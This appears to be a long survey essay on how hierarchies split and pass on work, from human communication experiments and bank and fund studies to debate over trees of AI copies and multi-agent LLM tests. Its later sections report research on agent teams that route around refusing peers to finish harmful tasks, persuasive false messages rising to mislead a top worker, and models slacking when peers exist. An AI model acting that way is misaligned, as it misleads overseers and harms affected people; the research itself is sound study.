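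Leavitt tested four communication patterns (a wheel, a circle, a chain and a Y shape), with five groups in each pattern and 15 problems per group. In the wheel, four people could communicate only with a fifth in the centre, while in the circle each person could communicate with two neighbours. The wheel groups sent few messages and quickly settled into an orderly routine. The circle groups were erratic, sent many messages and had no leader, though their members enjoyed the work more.

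The wheel won even though the circle allows a faster solution. Suppose each person can send one message per unit of time and receive any number. In the wheel, the four outer members send their symbols to the centre in the first unit, and the centre takes four more units to send each of them the answer, for a total of five units and eight messages. A well-coordinated circle can finish in three units with 14 messages. But its members would have to agree on who sends what to whom at every step, whereas members of the wheel have almost no choice to make.

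Herbert Simon, who had the idea of nearly decomposable systems, and Harold Guetzkow pursued this distinction in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955). They added groups whose members could all communicate with each other, and gave every group time between problems to discuss how to organise. Most of the fully connected groups eventually chose a central person and then worked about as fast as the wheels. Few circles managed to organise this way. The network therefore mattered mainly because it made a good routine easier or harder to find.

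Practice didn't always lead to a hierarchy. In *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, Shaw and Rothschild (1956) kept groups in the same network for several days. Fully connected groups mostly continued to send everything to everyone. Groups whose members could each reach several others, but not all, appeared "completely disorganized". Guetzkow and Simon's results may have differed because their groups had time set aside for planning.

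The symbol task suits a central worker especially well because it is associative, meaning that the symbols common to two cards can be compared with a third card in any order, and because no message needs to be longer than a list of symbols. In a 1964 review of such experiments, Marvin Shaw found that centralised networks were faster in 14 of 18 comparisons on simple tasks like this one, while decentralised networks were faster in all 18 comparisons on complex tasks. In a typical complex problem, each person had some of the facts about an office move, such as the number of desks or the capacity of a truck, and they had to work out how many trucks were needed. Shaw argued that the central person became overloaded with messages and questions while the others waited.

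Centralised groups also struggled when they had no shared vocabulary. In a 1953 experiment by Josiah Macy, Lee Christie and Duncan Luce, group members had to find which marble they all had in common. Plain-coloured marbles were easy to describe, but cloudy, streaked ones had no obvious names, and two people could use the same words for different marbles. Circle groups gradually agreed on descriptions and made fewer mistakes. Groups with a central person improved much less because the outer members could not check one another's meaning.

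These groups had only a few members and two or three levels, so no central person reported to another several levels up. Still, the experiments suggest that a tree's advantages depend on the task. A central worker is useful when reports are short and everyone understands them the same way, but becomes a bottleneck when reports lead to further questions.

### Messages retold along a chain

In Bartlett's experiment, a drawing of an owl became a cat after eighteen copies, which shows how far a message can drift. In the 1940s the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman measured how quickly a message loses detail. They had one person describe a picture to a second person who could not see it, who then told a third, and so on. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, even though hardly any time passed between them.

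Allport and Postman found that most of the loss came in the early retellings. Once the description was short, people could remember and repeat it almost unchanged. Williamson's formula for control loss assumes that each step keeps the same fraction, which here would be about 80% per retelling. That assumption understates the loss from the first summary and overstates the loss from later ones. In a decomposition tree, adding another level may therefore matter less than what the lowest workers report.

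People passing on a message don't always keep what the next person needs. Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues (2015) had ten-person chains discuss the risks of triclosan, a disputed antibacterial chemical, after the first person had read articles about it. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and different chains ended up with different content. The chains preserved people's judgements of the risk better than the facts, because speakers shaped the message to fit what they already believed. A manager at the top of such a chain could receive a clear verdict with little of the evidence behind it.

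The people in these chains had different knowledge and preconceptions, which probably caused some of the distortion. The experiments cannot show how much would remain if the same person or model filled every position. Whether identical workers would avoid the failings of human organisations is a separate dispute.

Passing on an explanation can even do harm. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked chains of five people to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving weights along its spokes. Each person saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels got faster along the chain, but people's understanding of the physics did not improve. In some chains, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their successors did no better, and an incomplete theory often led them to explore fewer arrangements.

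## Evidence from firms, banks and funds

Most people in these experiments were strangers who worked together for minutes or hours. Colleagues in a bank may know each other for years, which should help them understand one another's reports. But they also have careers to protect, so a report can be poor for two reasons. Garicano and Prat distinguish cognitive costs, the time and effort people need to exchange and use information, from incentive problems, which arise when people want different things. Only the cognitive costs carry over directly to a tree of workers who share a goal. Records from firms show that hierarchy changes how people use information, but they rarely show whether cognitive costs or incentive problems are responsible.

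### Hard and soft information

If audited accounts show that a company's profit is 10% of its assets, a loan officer can send that figure to a manager in another city, who can check it and will understand it the same way. Economists call this hard information. Soft information, such as an impression from a factory visit that the managers are competent, is difficult to put into a form that others can use or check. In the iron trial, "91 and 64" is hard information, while a worker's feeling that the paper was carelessly written is soft.

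Soft information, strictly defined, can't be written down, so it would never appear in a bank's files. Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, therefore studied what they call subjective information, meaning written grades that an outsider can't verify. They used the files of all 424 corporate clients of a large multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. For each client, a loan officer collected audited figures, visited the firm and graded it from 1 to 7 on 18 attributes, such as its technology and its ability to act decisively. The bank combined the audited figures into an objective index and the grades into a subjective index. Someone at one of five levels, from the loan officer up, then approved the credit.

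At the two lowest levels, clients whose subjective index was one standard deviation higher received about 50% more credit, but at the three higher levels the subjective index made almost no difference. The objective index added nothing at the low levels once the grades were taken into account, but at the high levels a difference of one standard deviation was associated with more than twice as much credit.

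Larger clients more often went to higher levels, and audited figures may be more informative about large firms. Liberti and Mian could partly rule out this explanation because rules in the bank's manual set the approval level before the loan officer visited, based on loan size, credit history and similar facts. When they compared clients of the same loan officer and controlled for the facts used in those rules, both shifts remained, though the estimates were less precise.

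The change also came suddenly, at the third level. Second-level approvers relied on the grades about as much as the loan officers did. They always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, while approvers at the top two levels always worked elsewhere. At the third level, 17 clients had an approver in the same branch and 37 had one elsewhere. The approvers elsewhere relied more on the objective index. They also seemed to rely less on the grades, but 54 clients are too few to be sure. Being able to ask the loan officer in person may therefore matter more than the number of levels.

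The bank had tried to make the grades comparable. For example, a 3 for professionalism meant the firm had professionals in some key positions, and a 5 meant it had them in all key positions in operations and management. Yet the weight on the grades for management quality and competitive position fell the most. It fell less for grades that an approver could partly check, such as the outlook for the client's industry. So a shared scoring guide may not be enough to make one worker's judgement useful to another who can't question it.

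The loss of weight could have several causes. A distant approver may not know how strict a particular officer is. An officer who knows from the start that someone else will decide may put less effort into the visit or deliberately distort the grades. Liberti and Mian consider distortion unlikely, since it should also have affected approvals at the second level, but they do not choose between poor communication and lower effort. Liberti found in 2004 that loan officers with more formal authority worked harder at collecting soft information, so incentives probably play some part.

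It's also unclear whether the bank lost anything. Clients approved at high and low levels did not differ systematically in later defaults or profits, although Argentina's 2001 economic crisis makes these poor measures of the original decisions. The files leave out every application the bank rejected.

### Adding a layer to a bank branch

Skrastins and Vig (2019), in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, could measure harm more directly because they followed the same bank branches before and after they gained or lost a layer of management. They studied a state-owned Indian bank with about 2,000 branches from 1999 to early 2006. If a branch's loans and deposits stayed above a fixed threshold for two years, it gained a layer, headed by a more senior manager who could overrule the managers below. If they stayed below the branch's threshold, it lost a layer. About 500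 branches changed.

Skrastins and Vig compared these branches with others that had not changed. They looked only at first-time personal loans of less than 500,000 rupees (about $11,000), which a junior manager could approve in any branch.

| Small loans to new borrowers | Effect of one more layer |
|---|---|
| Total new lending | Down 9.9% |
| Average loan size | Down 5.4% |
| Share of debt more than 60 days late within a year | Up 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 4.2% |
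| Return on loans | Down 1 percentage point, from an average of 7% |
| Spread of loan sizes (the range of the middle half) | Down 12.3% |

The narrower spread suggests why the loans got worse. A manager who can tell good borrowers from bad will lend them different amounts even if their applications look the same on paper, while a manager who can't will lend them similar amounts. Branches that changed managers without adding a layer showed no such effects, so an unfamiliar boss does not explain the results.

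Adding a layer had opposite effects on large and small loans. Before a branch gained the layer, it had to post applications above its limit to a regional or higher office, where decisions took about two months, compared with ten days inside a branch. The new senior manager could approve many of these loans at the branch. The branch then became 3.3 percentage points more likely to make a large loan in a given quarter, and the terms of these loans varied more. The reorganisation had moved the final decision closer to large borrowers and further from small ones.

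Within the branch, the gains on large loans did not make up for the losses on small ones. But the change also reduced the regional offices' workload, and the bank as a whole became more profitable over the period. Skrastins and Vig had no second bank to compare it with, so they could not say whether the reorganisation helped.

Lending fell by about 6% when the first added layer took a branch from the lowest to the middle level, and by about 20% when the second took it from the middle to the highest. In Allport and Postman's retellings, by contrast, most detail disappeared early. But a new layer in a branch changes who can overrule whom, as well as adding a retelling.

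The losses can't be attributed to communication alone. Managers in all branches had the same promotion prospects and the same responsibility for bad loans, but someone who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate a borrower. Skrastins and Vig leave open whether communication or this weaker incentive explains the losses.

But conflicting interests clearly affected the value of the extra layer. The harm was smaller in states where more people reported paying bribes for banking services, and in the most corrupt state, where 39% had paid one, the estimated harm disappeared or became a benefit. When a superior there disregards a junior manager's impression of a borrower, the bank may lose real knowledge, but it may also avoid a loan the manager was bribed to recommend. Extra review is therefore worth more when reports may be dishonest than when they are honest but hard to convey.

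### More approvals in mutual funds

In the loan studies, the bank's structure affected what the approver knew. Structure can also affect decisions through the number of people who must approve them. In Sah and Stiglitz's screening model, requiring more approvals reduces bad choices but increases missed opportunities. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test of this prediction, using more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds.

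Most organisations keep no record of the options they turned down, but American mutual funds must report their holdings every quarter, so a researcher can list the shares that a fund could have bought but didn't. Csaszar counted a purchase as a mistake if the share then did worse than the average of the shares available to the fund, and counted a failure to buy as a missed opportunity if the share did at least as well as that average. A fund will make more bad purchases by chance if most of its options are bad, so Csaszar compared each fund's errors with those expected from picking at random from the same shares.

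The analyst firm Morningstar describes how each fund makes decisions. In one fund, three management firms each chose ten shares independently. In another, a team of seven examined every purchase together. As the model predicts, funds that required everyone's agreement bought fewer shares, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones than funds where any manager could buy alone. Csaszar had expected any effect to be small, because share prices are hard to predict. The two kinds of error offset each other, and the structure did not affect the funds' returns.

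When Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they all had to agree, so some funds may be in the wrong group. The trade-off follows from counting the votes of people who sometimes misjudge, so it would appear even among workers who communicate well and share a goal. But fund managers may also copy one another or give in to a powerful colleague, and it is impossible to tell these influences from honest misjudgement in the records.

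Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* reports later research by Saurin Patel, Sergei Sarkissian and Yu Xia, who found that teams with more equal decision-making earned higher returns than hierarchical ones. This doesn't contradict Csaszar's result, because a team of equals can still require unanimity.

### Layers, knowledge and technology

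In Garicano's theory of the knowledge hierarchy, workers pass rare problems up to managers who know more. The theory predicts that when a growing firm adds a layer at the top, everyone below can know less, because the new layer can handle the rare problems. If the firm grows without adding a layer, it has to increase its employees' knowledge at every level so that each manager can serve more people.

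*The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) tested this with 2002 to 2007 records covering about 90% of the value produced by French manufacturing. It used wages as a measure of knowledge and sorted employees by occupation into up to four layers: clerks and manual workers, supervisors, senior staff, and directors. When firms grew and added a layer, average wages fell in every layer they already had, but when they grew without adding one, average wages rose in every layer. Both patterns reversed when firms shrank.

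Firms that added a layer lowered average pay by hiring less experienced people, without cutting anyone's wages. Firms that grew without adding a layer hired people with more formal education, especially at the bottom. Caliendo and colleagues interpret this to mean that people learn to solve common problems at school and rare ones through experience.

The results fit a model in which everyone wants the same thing and only knowledge and managers' time are scarce. They don't measure how much information the firms lost between layers, and Caliendo and colleagues did not design the analysis to establish cause and effect. Firms usually add a layer when they are expanding a lot, so rapid hiring of junior staff could explain some of the fall in average wages. The firms also fit the theory imperfectly, since only slightly more than half of those with four layers had at least as many hours of work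 in each layer as in the one above.

Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen ran a sharper test of the theory in 2014, using data on manufacturers in the United States and Europe. The theory predicts that decisions move down a hierarchy when knowledge becomes easier to acquire, and up when communication becomes easier. Plant managers had more freedom to decide where firms had software that combined data on production, stocks and sales. Production workers had more freedom where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less freedom where firms had internal networks, which make it easier to ask a superior.

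Bloom and colleagues strengthened the causal case by using differences in technology use caused by factors outside the firm, such as telephone regulation. Their results support an explanation based on the costs of knowledge and communication. But software that informs a plant manager can also help headquarters monitor the plant, so some of the manager's added freedom may come from easier supervision.

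### Firms choose what to divide

Indian branches with more layers were more often in large cities, where borrowers differ from those in the countryside, so a simple comparison of branches makes hierarchy look better for lending than it is. In branches at the highest level, 2.4% of the value of new loans was late within a year, compared with 4.6% at the lowest level, and returns were higher too. Skrastins and Vig could see the harm from hierarchy only by following branches through a change of level. French firms with four layers produced about 44 times as much value on average as firms with one, but this does not mean that layers made them productive, because successful firms add layers as they grow.

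Organisations also choose tasks that suit their structure. *Organizational Diseconomies in the Mutual Fund Industry* shows that centralised funds invest more in companies with hard information available, while decentralised funds prefer companies that require soft information. Each kind outperforms the other on the companies it favours. Comparing their overall returns could therefore miss most of what a fund would lose by using the wrong structure.

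An organization's structure may change when its information changes. In *Information, credit, and organization*, Liberti, Seru and Vig studied a large Argentine bank after it obtained more outside credit records on some of its borrowers. The bank widened the responsibilities of the loan officers who dealt with those borrowers, and of their superiors.

This kind of choice makes hierarchies look less wasteful than they would if they had to take every task. Suppose a bank loses 10% of the useful information when it sends head office an application with good accounts, and 60% when the application depends on personal knowledge. If nine in ten of the applications it sends have good accounts, the average loss is 15%. If it had to send equal numbers of both kinds, the loss would be 35%. Banks that chose badly may also have shrunk or closed, and dropped out of the data. The Argentine bank in Liberti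 and Mian's study, for example, was the third largest in the country.

The rule for upgrading branches partly avoids this problem, since it applied to any branch that grew large enough, whether or not another layer suited its borrowers. But the study covered only loans that a bank already considered worth handling, whereas a decomposition tree can be given any question. Few companies divide the writing of a novel or the proof of a theorem among a hundred employees, so company records contain almost no evidence about how badly that would go.

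## Whether copies of one agent would share the failings of human organisations

The firms and teams described so far consisted of different people. In HCH, an idealised tree of people who can each consult copies of the same tree, copies of one person fill every position, and in a trained system the workers are copies of one model. In 2022 several AI safety researchers argued online about whether such a tree would still fail in the ways human organisations do.

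### An unlimited bureaucracy

John Wentworth, who began the argument, called HCH a bureaucracy of unlimited size and expected it to fail as bureaucracies do, though he presented this as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. Defenders of HCH often say that its members only want to help, while real officials are busy with office politics. Wentworth replied that most real officials want to help too, and that their organisations work badly because people rarely find a good way to divide a problem that nobody has divided before, and because it is hard to tell which of several answers is best without knowing the subject.

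One of Wentworth's examples was a contract that a business owner and a lawyer write together. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but not the law, and the lawyer doesn't know the business. Wentworth expected an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the pair would, even though people have had centuries of practice and good financial reasons to close the gap.

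Another participant objected that companies plainly gain from hiring. Among start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator, a company's value at sale or listing rises roughly in line with its number of employees. Wentworth thought that hiring mostly results from success, and pointed to Instagram, which had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He accepted that some problems divide well, as production lines show. But a plan to make AI safe by decomposition requires dividing every subproblem that arises, and a single one that can't be divided could stop it. If 99% of subproblems can be divided and the plan involves 500 of them, the chance that all 500 can be divided is under 1%.

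This matters less if one worker can solve the whole awkward subproblem. A model that finishes a day's programming by itself can sometimes do so, though a person with ten minutes usually can't. The danger Wentworth described therefore shrinks as individual workers become able to handle larger pieces.

### How a persuasive message reaches the top

Wentworth also proposed a way for a tree of well-meaning workers to mislead its top worker. Suppose a worker far down stops answering its question about iron tablets and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument convinces the worker above, it moves up a level. Managers can't pass on everything, so the messages that get through many levels are the convincing ones, whether or not they are true. A larger tree has more workers who might produce such a message, so its most persuasive message is likely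 to be more persuasive.

A simple calculation shows when size makes this worse. Let p be the chance that a worker produces a false message of this kind, q the chance that each superior accepts it and passes it on, and s the span. There are sᵈ workers d levels below the top, so the top worker accepts an average of

p(sq)ᵈ

false messages from that level. If sq is less than 1, distant levels contribute less than near ones. Take a span of 10 and one false message per 1,000 workers. If superiors accept 5% of these messages, the whole tree delivers at most one false message per 1,000 questions, however deep it is. If they accept 20%, a tree with four levels below the top delivers about 30 per 1,000 questions, and one with ten levels delivers about two on every question. A manager with ten subordinates therefore has to reject more than nine in ten.

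A chain of managers catches fewer false messages when the managers are copies of one agent. Suppose each manager accepts half of all false messages. If four managers judge independently, one false message in 16 gets past all of them, but if they are copies that all accept the same half, half get past. Real copies would let through a share somewhere in between, because they have seen different parts of the work.

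Proponents of amplification also take this danger seriously. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), a summary that Christiano endorsed, Alex Zhu warned that "some weirdly compelling argument" might make a group of aligned agents behave unpredictably. Security amplification is meant to reduce the number of such inputs. Wentworth guessed that copies of him would watch for persuasive nonsense and cope with it, but he distrusted the guess because most people probably think an organisation of their own copies would work well. He was more hopeful about a tree that could run experiments. A test can show that a claim is false even when every reader finds it convincing, just as anyone can check "91 and 64" against the table.

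### Conflicting interests and limited attention

Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that lessons from human institutions carry over to HCH. People in an institution have different interests, even when most of them consciously try to help, and they are expensive, so the institution has to economise on them, whereas HCH has neither problem. Dai argued that the economic theories of why firms exist and where they waste effort all assume conflicting interests. Without that assumption, most of the waste would disappear from the models, and it would be hard to explain why large firms exist when everyone could work as an independent contractor.

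Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same literature. He thought the main limit was credit assignment, or working out whose contribution made a result good or bad. Economists usually treat this as a matter of rewards, but he thought the information mattered at least as much. For example, people can learn from a price how scarce something is, even if they all want the same outcome.

A third participant supported this with a story from a shared house during the Covid-19 pandemic. The housemates had spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection that a person brought home. Even though they trusted each other to report honestly, the charge saved a great deal of discussion because nobody had to understand the details of anyone else's plans.

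Dai agreed that prices carry information, but argued that detailed, laborious work need not be a problem for a tree of agents with unlimited free labour, whereas a worker with private interests has a reason to distort the price. Wentworth replied from experience that start-ups of about 20 people still had plenty of coordination problems, even though the people mostly wanted the same thing and did not compete for credit.

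Economic research on incentive problems supports Dai's description, but the less developed research on what Garicano and Prat call cognitive costs does not. The workers in Radner's model share a goal and never make mistakes, but however many there are, they need at least 7 units of time to add 40 figures. The managers of the two coat shops both want the firm to do well, but they lose money because neither knows what the other knows. Wentworth complained that economists use conflicting goals to justify prices, and said he knew of no mathematics in which a team with one goal uses prices internally, although Groves and Radner had published such a model in 1972.

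Coordination problems also occur in networks of computers, which have no self-interest. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists several that teams of models have too, including conflicting versions of shared data, time spent on messages, and slow members that hold up the rest.

Dai's point about free labour is stronger. In Garicano's theory, the pyramid exists because expert time is scarce, and cheap copies of an expert remove that scarcity. Managers who cost nothing also remove the limit on size in Van Zandt's model, provided the hierarchy can keep adding levels. But adding copies does not give the top worker more time to read or help a manager work out which missing fact to ask about.

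| Failing in human organisations | Among copies of one model |
|---|---|
| Reports distorted by bribes, careers or rivalry | Should disappear if every copy pursues the assigned task |
| Too few experts to answer questions | Disappears if copying is cheap |
| Departments with different vocabularies | Smaller, though shorthand from one branch can still puzzle another |
| Delay in combining reports | Remains, but each step is faster |
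| Facts missing from briefings and summaries | Remains |
| Parts of a task that depend on one another | Remains |
| Colleagues who make the same mistake | Gets worse |

It is hard to say how much a tree of copies would gain from the first row. The bank studies found that added layers made loan officers' impressions less useful, but could not separate the effects of poor communication from those of weak incentives.

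### Less politics, better protocols, larger trees

Rohin Shah had been pessimistic in his forecast for Ought's relay, but he was more hopeful than Wentworth about HCH. He gave three main differences between a bureaucracy and a tree of copies.

The workers would care more about the task than typical officials, who in Shah's view don't pursue the goals their organisation exists for. Wentworth asked why a model trained to imitate people would be any better. Shah had in mind a system with roughly human skill at a task but without people's other desires, and admitted that producing one was probably the hard part. Shah added that even copies with ordinary human desires should have less politics because they are identical.

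The workers could also follow a much better protocol (an agreed procedure for dividing work and reporting back). Teaching a 40-hour course to 10,000 employees takes 400,000 hours of their time, while developers can refine one procedure and give it to every copy. Shah thought, without much confidence, that the relay players could have done significantly better with a protocol agreed in advance. Wentworth accepted this argument but said that if the whole scheme depended on good protocols, proposals should make them central and researchers should urgently test them on people.

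Finally, the tree could be far larger than any firm. After 100 rounds of amplification and distillation in which each worker asks two subquestions, the trained model approximates a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Shah expected such a tree to have strategies that no firm could use. Wentworth argued that the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and saw no reason to expect that trend to reverse at enormous sizes. Shah conceded that size helps only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the one before it, and brought up size mainly to warn against trusting intuitions about trees too large to picture.

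The two were closer on small groups. Shah expected a team of Shahs to do much better than one, given time to learn and adapt a protocol. Wentworth expected a small team of Wentworths to do far better than one. He thought a larger group of them would basically do fine too, but mainly because it would not use very many copies.

An engineer in the same discussion described a problem that a shared goal would not solve. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but in this engineer's experience they constantly explain things to each other, until their understanding of the project overlaps heavily. The engineer had worked on one project's algorithms, laser and chip specifications, and user requirements, without being the best person at any of these. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was to change the algorithm, and only someone who knew about both would notice. The engineer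 thought a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, would have wrecked the project.

Copies of a model start with much of this overlap because they all know something about lasers and algorithms, but they don't all know what the project decided last week. Developers can give every copy the full project record, but then each copy has far more to read, and the work is no longer divided into the small, mostly context-free pieces that factored cognition requires.

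### Workers with one day to learn

Four years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had asked in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) whether the workers' good intentions would reach the tree's final output. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person in a room answers Chinese questions by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. The room as a whole seems to understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order the meal they want. Similarly, thousands of kind workers who each carry out one step could together run a harmful plan that none of them understands.

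Yudkowsky's test case was a group of workers who each live for one day, starting with arithmetic and clever enough to learn algebra by evening. He asked whether any number of them, working one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. The only way he could see was for the workers to act as parts of a computer running some cleverer program. Their good intentions would then have no influence over what the program did.

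Christiano, whose replies appear alongside the objections, agreed that well-meaning workers can carry out a harmful search without knowing it. He based his case for safety on the view that misaligned behaviour comes from specific pressures that select for it, not on the idea that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. When a reader objected that such pressures are everywhere, Christiano said that removing them was a goal he had not yet achieved, and that he was still struggling with one of them, the spread of persuasive patterns among the workers.

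Distillation also changes the workers. According to Zhu, each newly trained agent is stronger than the one before it, though much weaker than the amplified group that trained it. If workers who know arithmetic can together work out algebra, the next model can start out knowing algebra, and a group of those models can attempt calculus, so the original workers never have to work it out themselves. Christiano added in the comments that only a few positions in the tree ever run at once, because the trained network stands in for the rest.

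This answers the example better than the worry behind it. A model can learn only what the previous group worked out, so progress stops at the first step that no group can manage. If a persuasive falsehood reaches the top of the hierarchy in one round, training may also teach it to every worker in the next. Christiano had offered the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a model of the process, but Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo's progress could be checked by whether it won games, whereas HCH's answers can be checked only against its own judgements. Christiano granted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

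The length of a worker's life mattered a good deal in the discussion that followed. One participant thought that 100,000 scientists with a week each could probably replace one scientist working for a year, since a newcomer might absorb earlier progress in a day or two. If each scientist spent two days of a five-day week reading, a year's work would take about 87 scientists working one after another. The same participant doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist working for a week. Christiano proposed dividing the knowledge as well as the labour, so that each worker looks after one condition that a theory must meet. He made an exception for skills that people acquire by practice and can't write down, which the tree would have to learn again from scratch.

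Christiano thought there was a good chance of showing with people, within a year or two, that tasks this difficult could be broken into tiny pieces. When asked about it two years later, he said work on easier questions was making reasonable progress, but much more slowly than he had hoped.

### Tests on teams of one model

Researchers can now test some of these claims directly by filling an organisation with copies of one model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, did this with a consultancy that wrote business proposals and a team that wrote software. The copies had different roles and a common goal. The researchers chose 12 tasks in which the most profitable course was harmful, such as raising a bank's profits when discriminatory lending would help.

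The organisations scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on following their developer's published standards of behaviour. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, which raised their ethics scores and lowered their business scores, but they still scored 2.27 points higher on ethics after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals.

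Two causes they identified closely match the 2022 argument. Workers given a narrow subtask lost sight of ethical limits that applied to the whole task, as one would expect when a briefing omits context. And when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and sent their contributions to colleagues who were still working, which made the agent that gathered the results less likely to refuse. Wentworth described this kind of selection, although here it removed objections instead of spreading a false argument. Simple reviews by other agents did not close the gap. However, the tasks were built to create this conflict, so the results are weak evidence of how often it arises in ordinary work.

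Superiors filter out some kinds of bad report better than others. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, gave eight models the role of a senior worker who reads reports from subordinates. When a lawyer's argument contained a false statement that the model could check against the court record, the error appeared as fact in only 2.9% of rulings. Models that summarised evidence from witnesses did worse. Depending on the model, between 20% and 65% of the claims they cited had lost both limitations the witness had attached. If four successive levels each lost limitations at these rates, between 1.5% and 41% of claims would reach the top with at least one limitation intact.

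In the same test, models judged scientific papers at two levels. The first copy of a model read three vague reviews that argued against a conference's actual decision and one detailed review that argued for it. The models sided with the vague majority 48% of the time, 17 percentage points more often than they reached that verdict from the paper alone. For Claude Opus 5, the difference was zero. A second copy then read the same material and the first copy's recommendation, and agreed with it in 933 of 944 cases. The second level therefore corrected almost nothing, whether the second copy deferred to the first or reached the same verdict independently.

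Xie and colleagues also tried something close to Shah's protocol, a short list of duties that told the senior workers to judge arguments rather than count votes. The rate of siding with the vague majority fell to 28%, no longer higher than when the models read the paper alone. But the models also became more likely to reject a well-argued majority that agreed with the real decision, and the second copy still endorsed the first 95% of the time. So one short instruction, given to every copy, can repair part of a fault that a firm would take much longer to train out of its staff.

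AI agents may show some human habits without having the human motives for them. People often make less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a test of 22,500 interactions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became much less accurate when they believed they had peers, though they had nothing to gain from doing less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loafing. Wentworth's suspicion that models trained on human behaviour would inherit its faults therefore holds for some models but not others.

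## Formal models of when language-model agents should split a task

Shah and Wentworth argued about trees of copies mainly from intuition. Since 2025, several research groups have used mathematics to study the narrower question of when a team of agents does better than one agent that has all the material. Some of their theorems show the single agent doing better, and others show the team doing better. The theorems make different assumptions about how well an agent uses a long record and who pays for extra attempts, so they don't contradict each other.

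### Why a summary cannot add information

The case for a single agent rests on the data processing inequality, a result in information theory which says that processing data can't add information about a question. A photocopy of a page, for example, can lose words but can't recover a word missing from the original.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, applied this to teams of agents. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team's members write from C. Then

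I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It follows that the single agent can be right at least as often. Suppose the team has a good rule for turning its messages into an answer. An agent with the whole record can write the same messages to itself and apply the same rule. It may also find a better rule that uses details missing from the messages. In the iron trial, an agent with the whole paper can extract "91 and 64" and stop there, or it can go on to read the footnote about why people left.

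The proof compares the best possible answers and doesn't account for the effort of finding them, so Tran and Kiela give the single agent and the multi-agent system the same budget for thinking. They also assume that the single agent uses its context perfectly, which is false if it overlooks a footnote.

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) shows that a single agent can do the work of any team of language models with the same total computation, up to a constant factor. A team can finish in fewer consecutive steps, but only by communicating more, much as Radner's workers reduced delay by doing extra additions. If communication stays fixed as the task grows, the team's only advantage is that it can take in more material.

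*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a similar result for decisions. A central decision maker with the same information as a network of delegates never does worse than the network, provided it uses that information perfectly. The delegates can do better only by obtaining new information, such as a test result. Without new information, the loss from communication is what someone who has read the message could still learn about the right answer from the full record, so it is zero if the message contains everything relevant.

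Sometimes no agent has all the evidence. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, showed that voting and debate can't convey more than the agents' pooled private information. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and two agents with independent evidence give the first answer chances of 60% and 70%. Together their evidence makes it 78% likely, but a vote records only that both agents chose it. Zhang and colleagues approximated this pooling by multiplying the agents' probabilities, which beat voting and debate on six sets of questions.

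### Reports that lead back to the record

These results assume that a manager can't check the original documents after receiving a message, but managers often can. In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Ao and colleagues studied what a short report should contain if the coordinator can reopen records at a cost.

Suppose a service centre has 100 appointments and enough staff for 99, so it needs one outside provider. Each appointment has a 10% chance of having a suitable provider, who is equally likely to be any of 100 people. A different specialist reads each appointment's record and can send the coordinator only a single yes or no. If the specialists report whether one particular person is available, the coordinator can complete the plan immediately about 10% of the time, but by Ao and colleagues' formula the coordinator must open about nine records on average, and in the worst case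 all 100. If they report whether anyone is available, the coordinator can almost never finish immediately but never needs to open more than one record.

Both reports are one bit long and perfectly accurate, but one is more useful because it leads the coordinator to the right record. A developer who judged the reports by how often they settle the matter immediately would choose the worse one. Ao and colleagues also found cases in which identical specialists should get different instructions: two should report whether anyone is available, and all the others should report on a particular person.

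### Question answering with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested their argument with four models from 2025 and earlier, on two sets of questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a certain prize-winning film was born. Each design had the same budget of thinking tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which the agents in a team had to share. Of the five team designs, one split the question into consecutive steps, one split it into parallel subtasks, and three had every agent work on the whole question.

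| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Split into consecutive steps | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Split into parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
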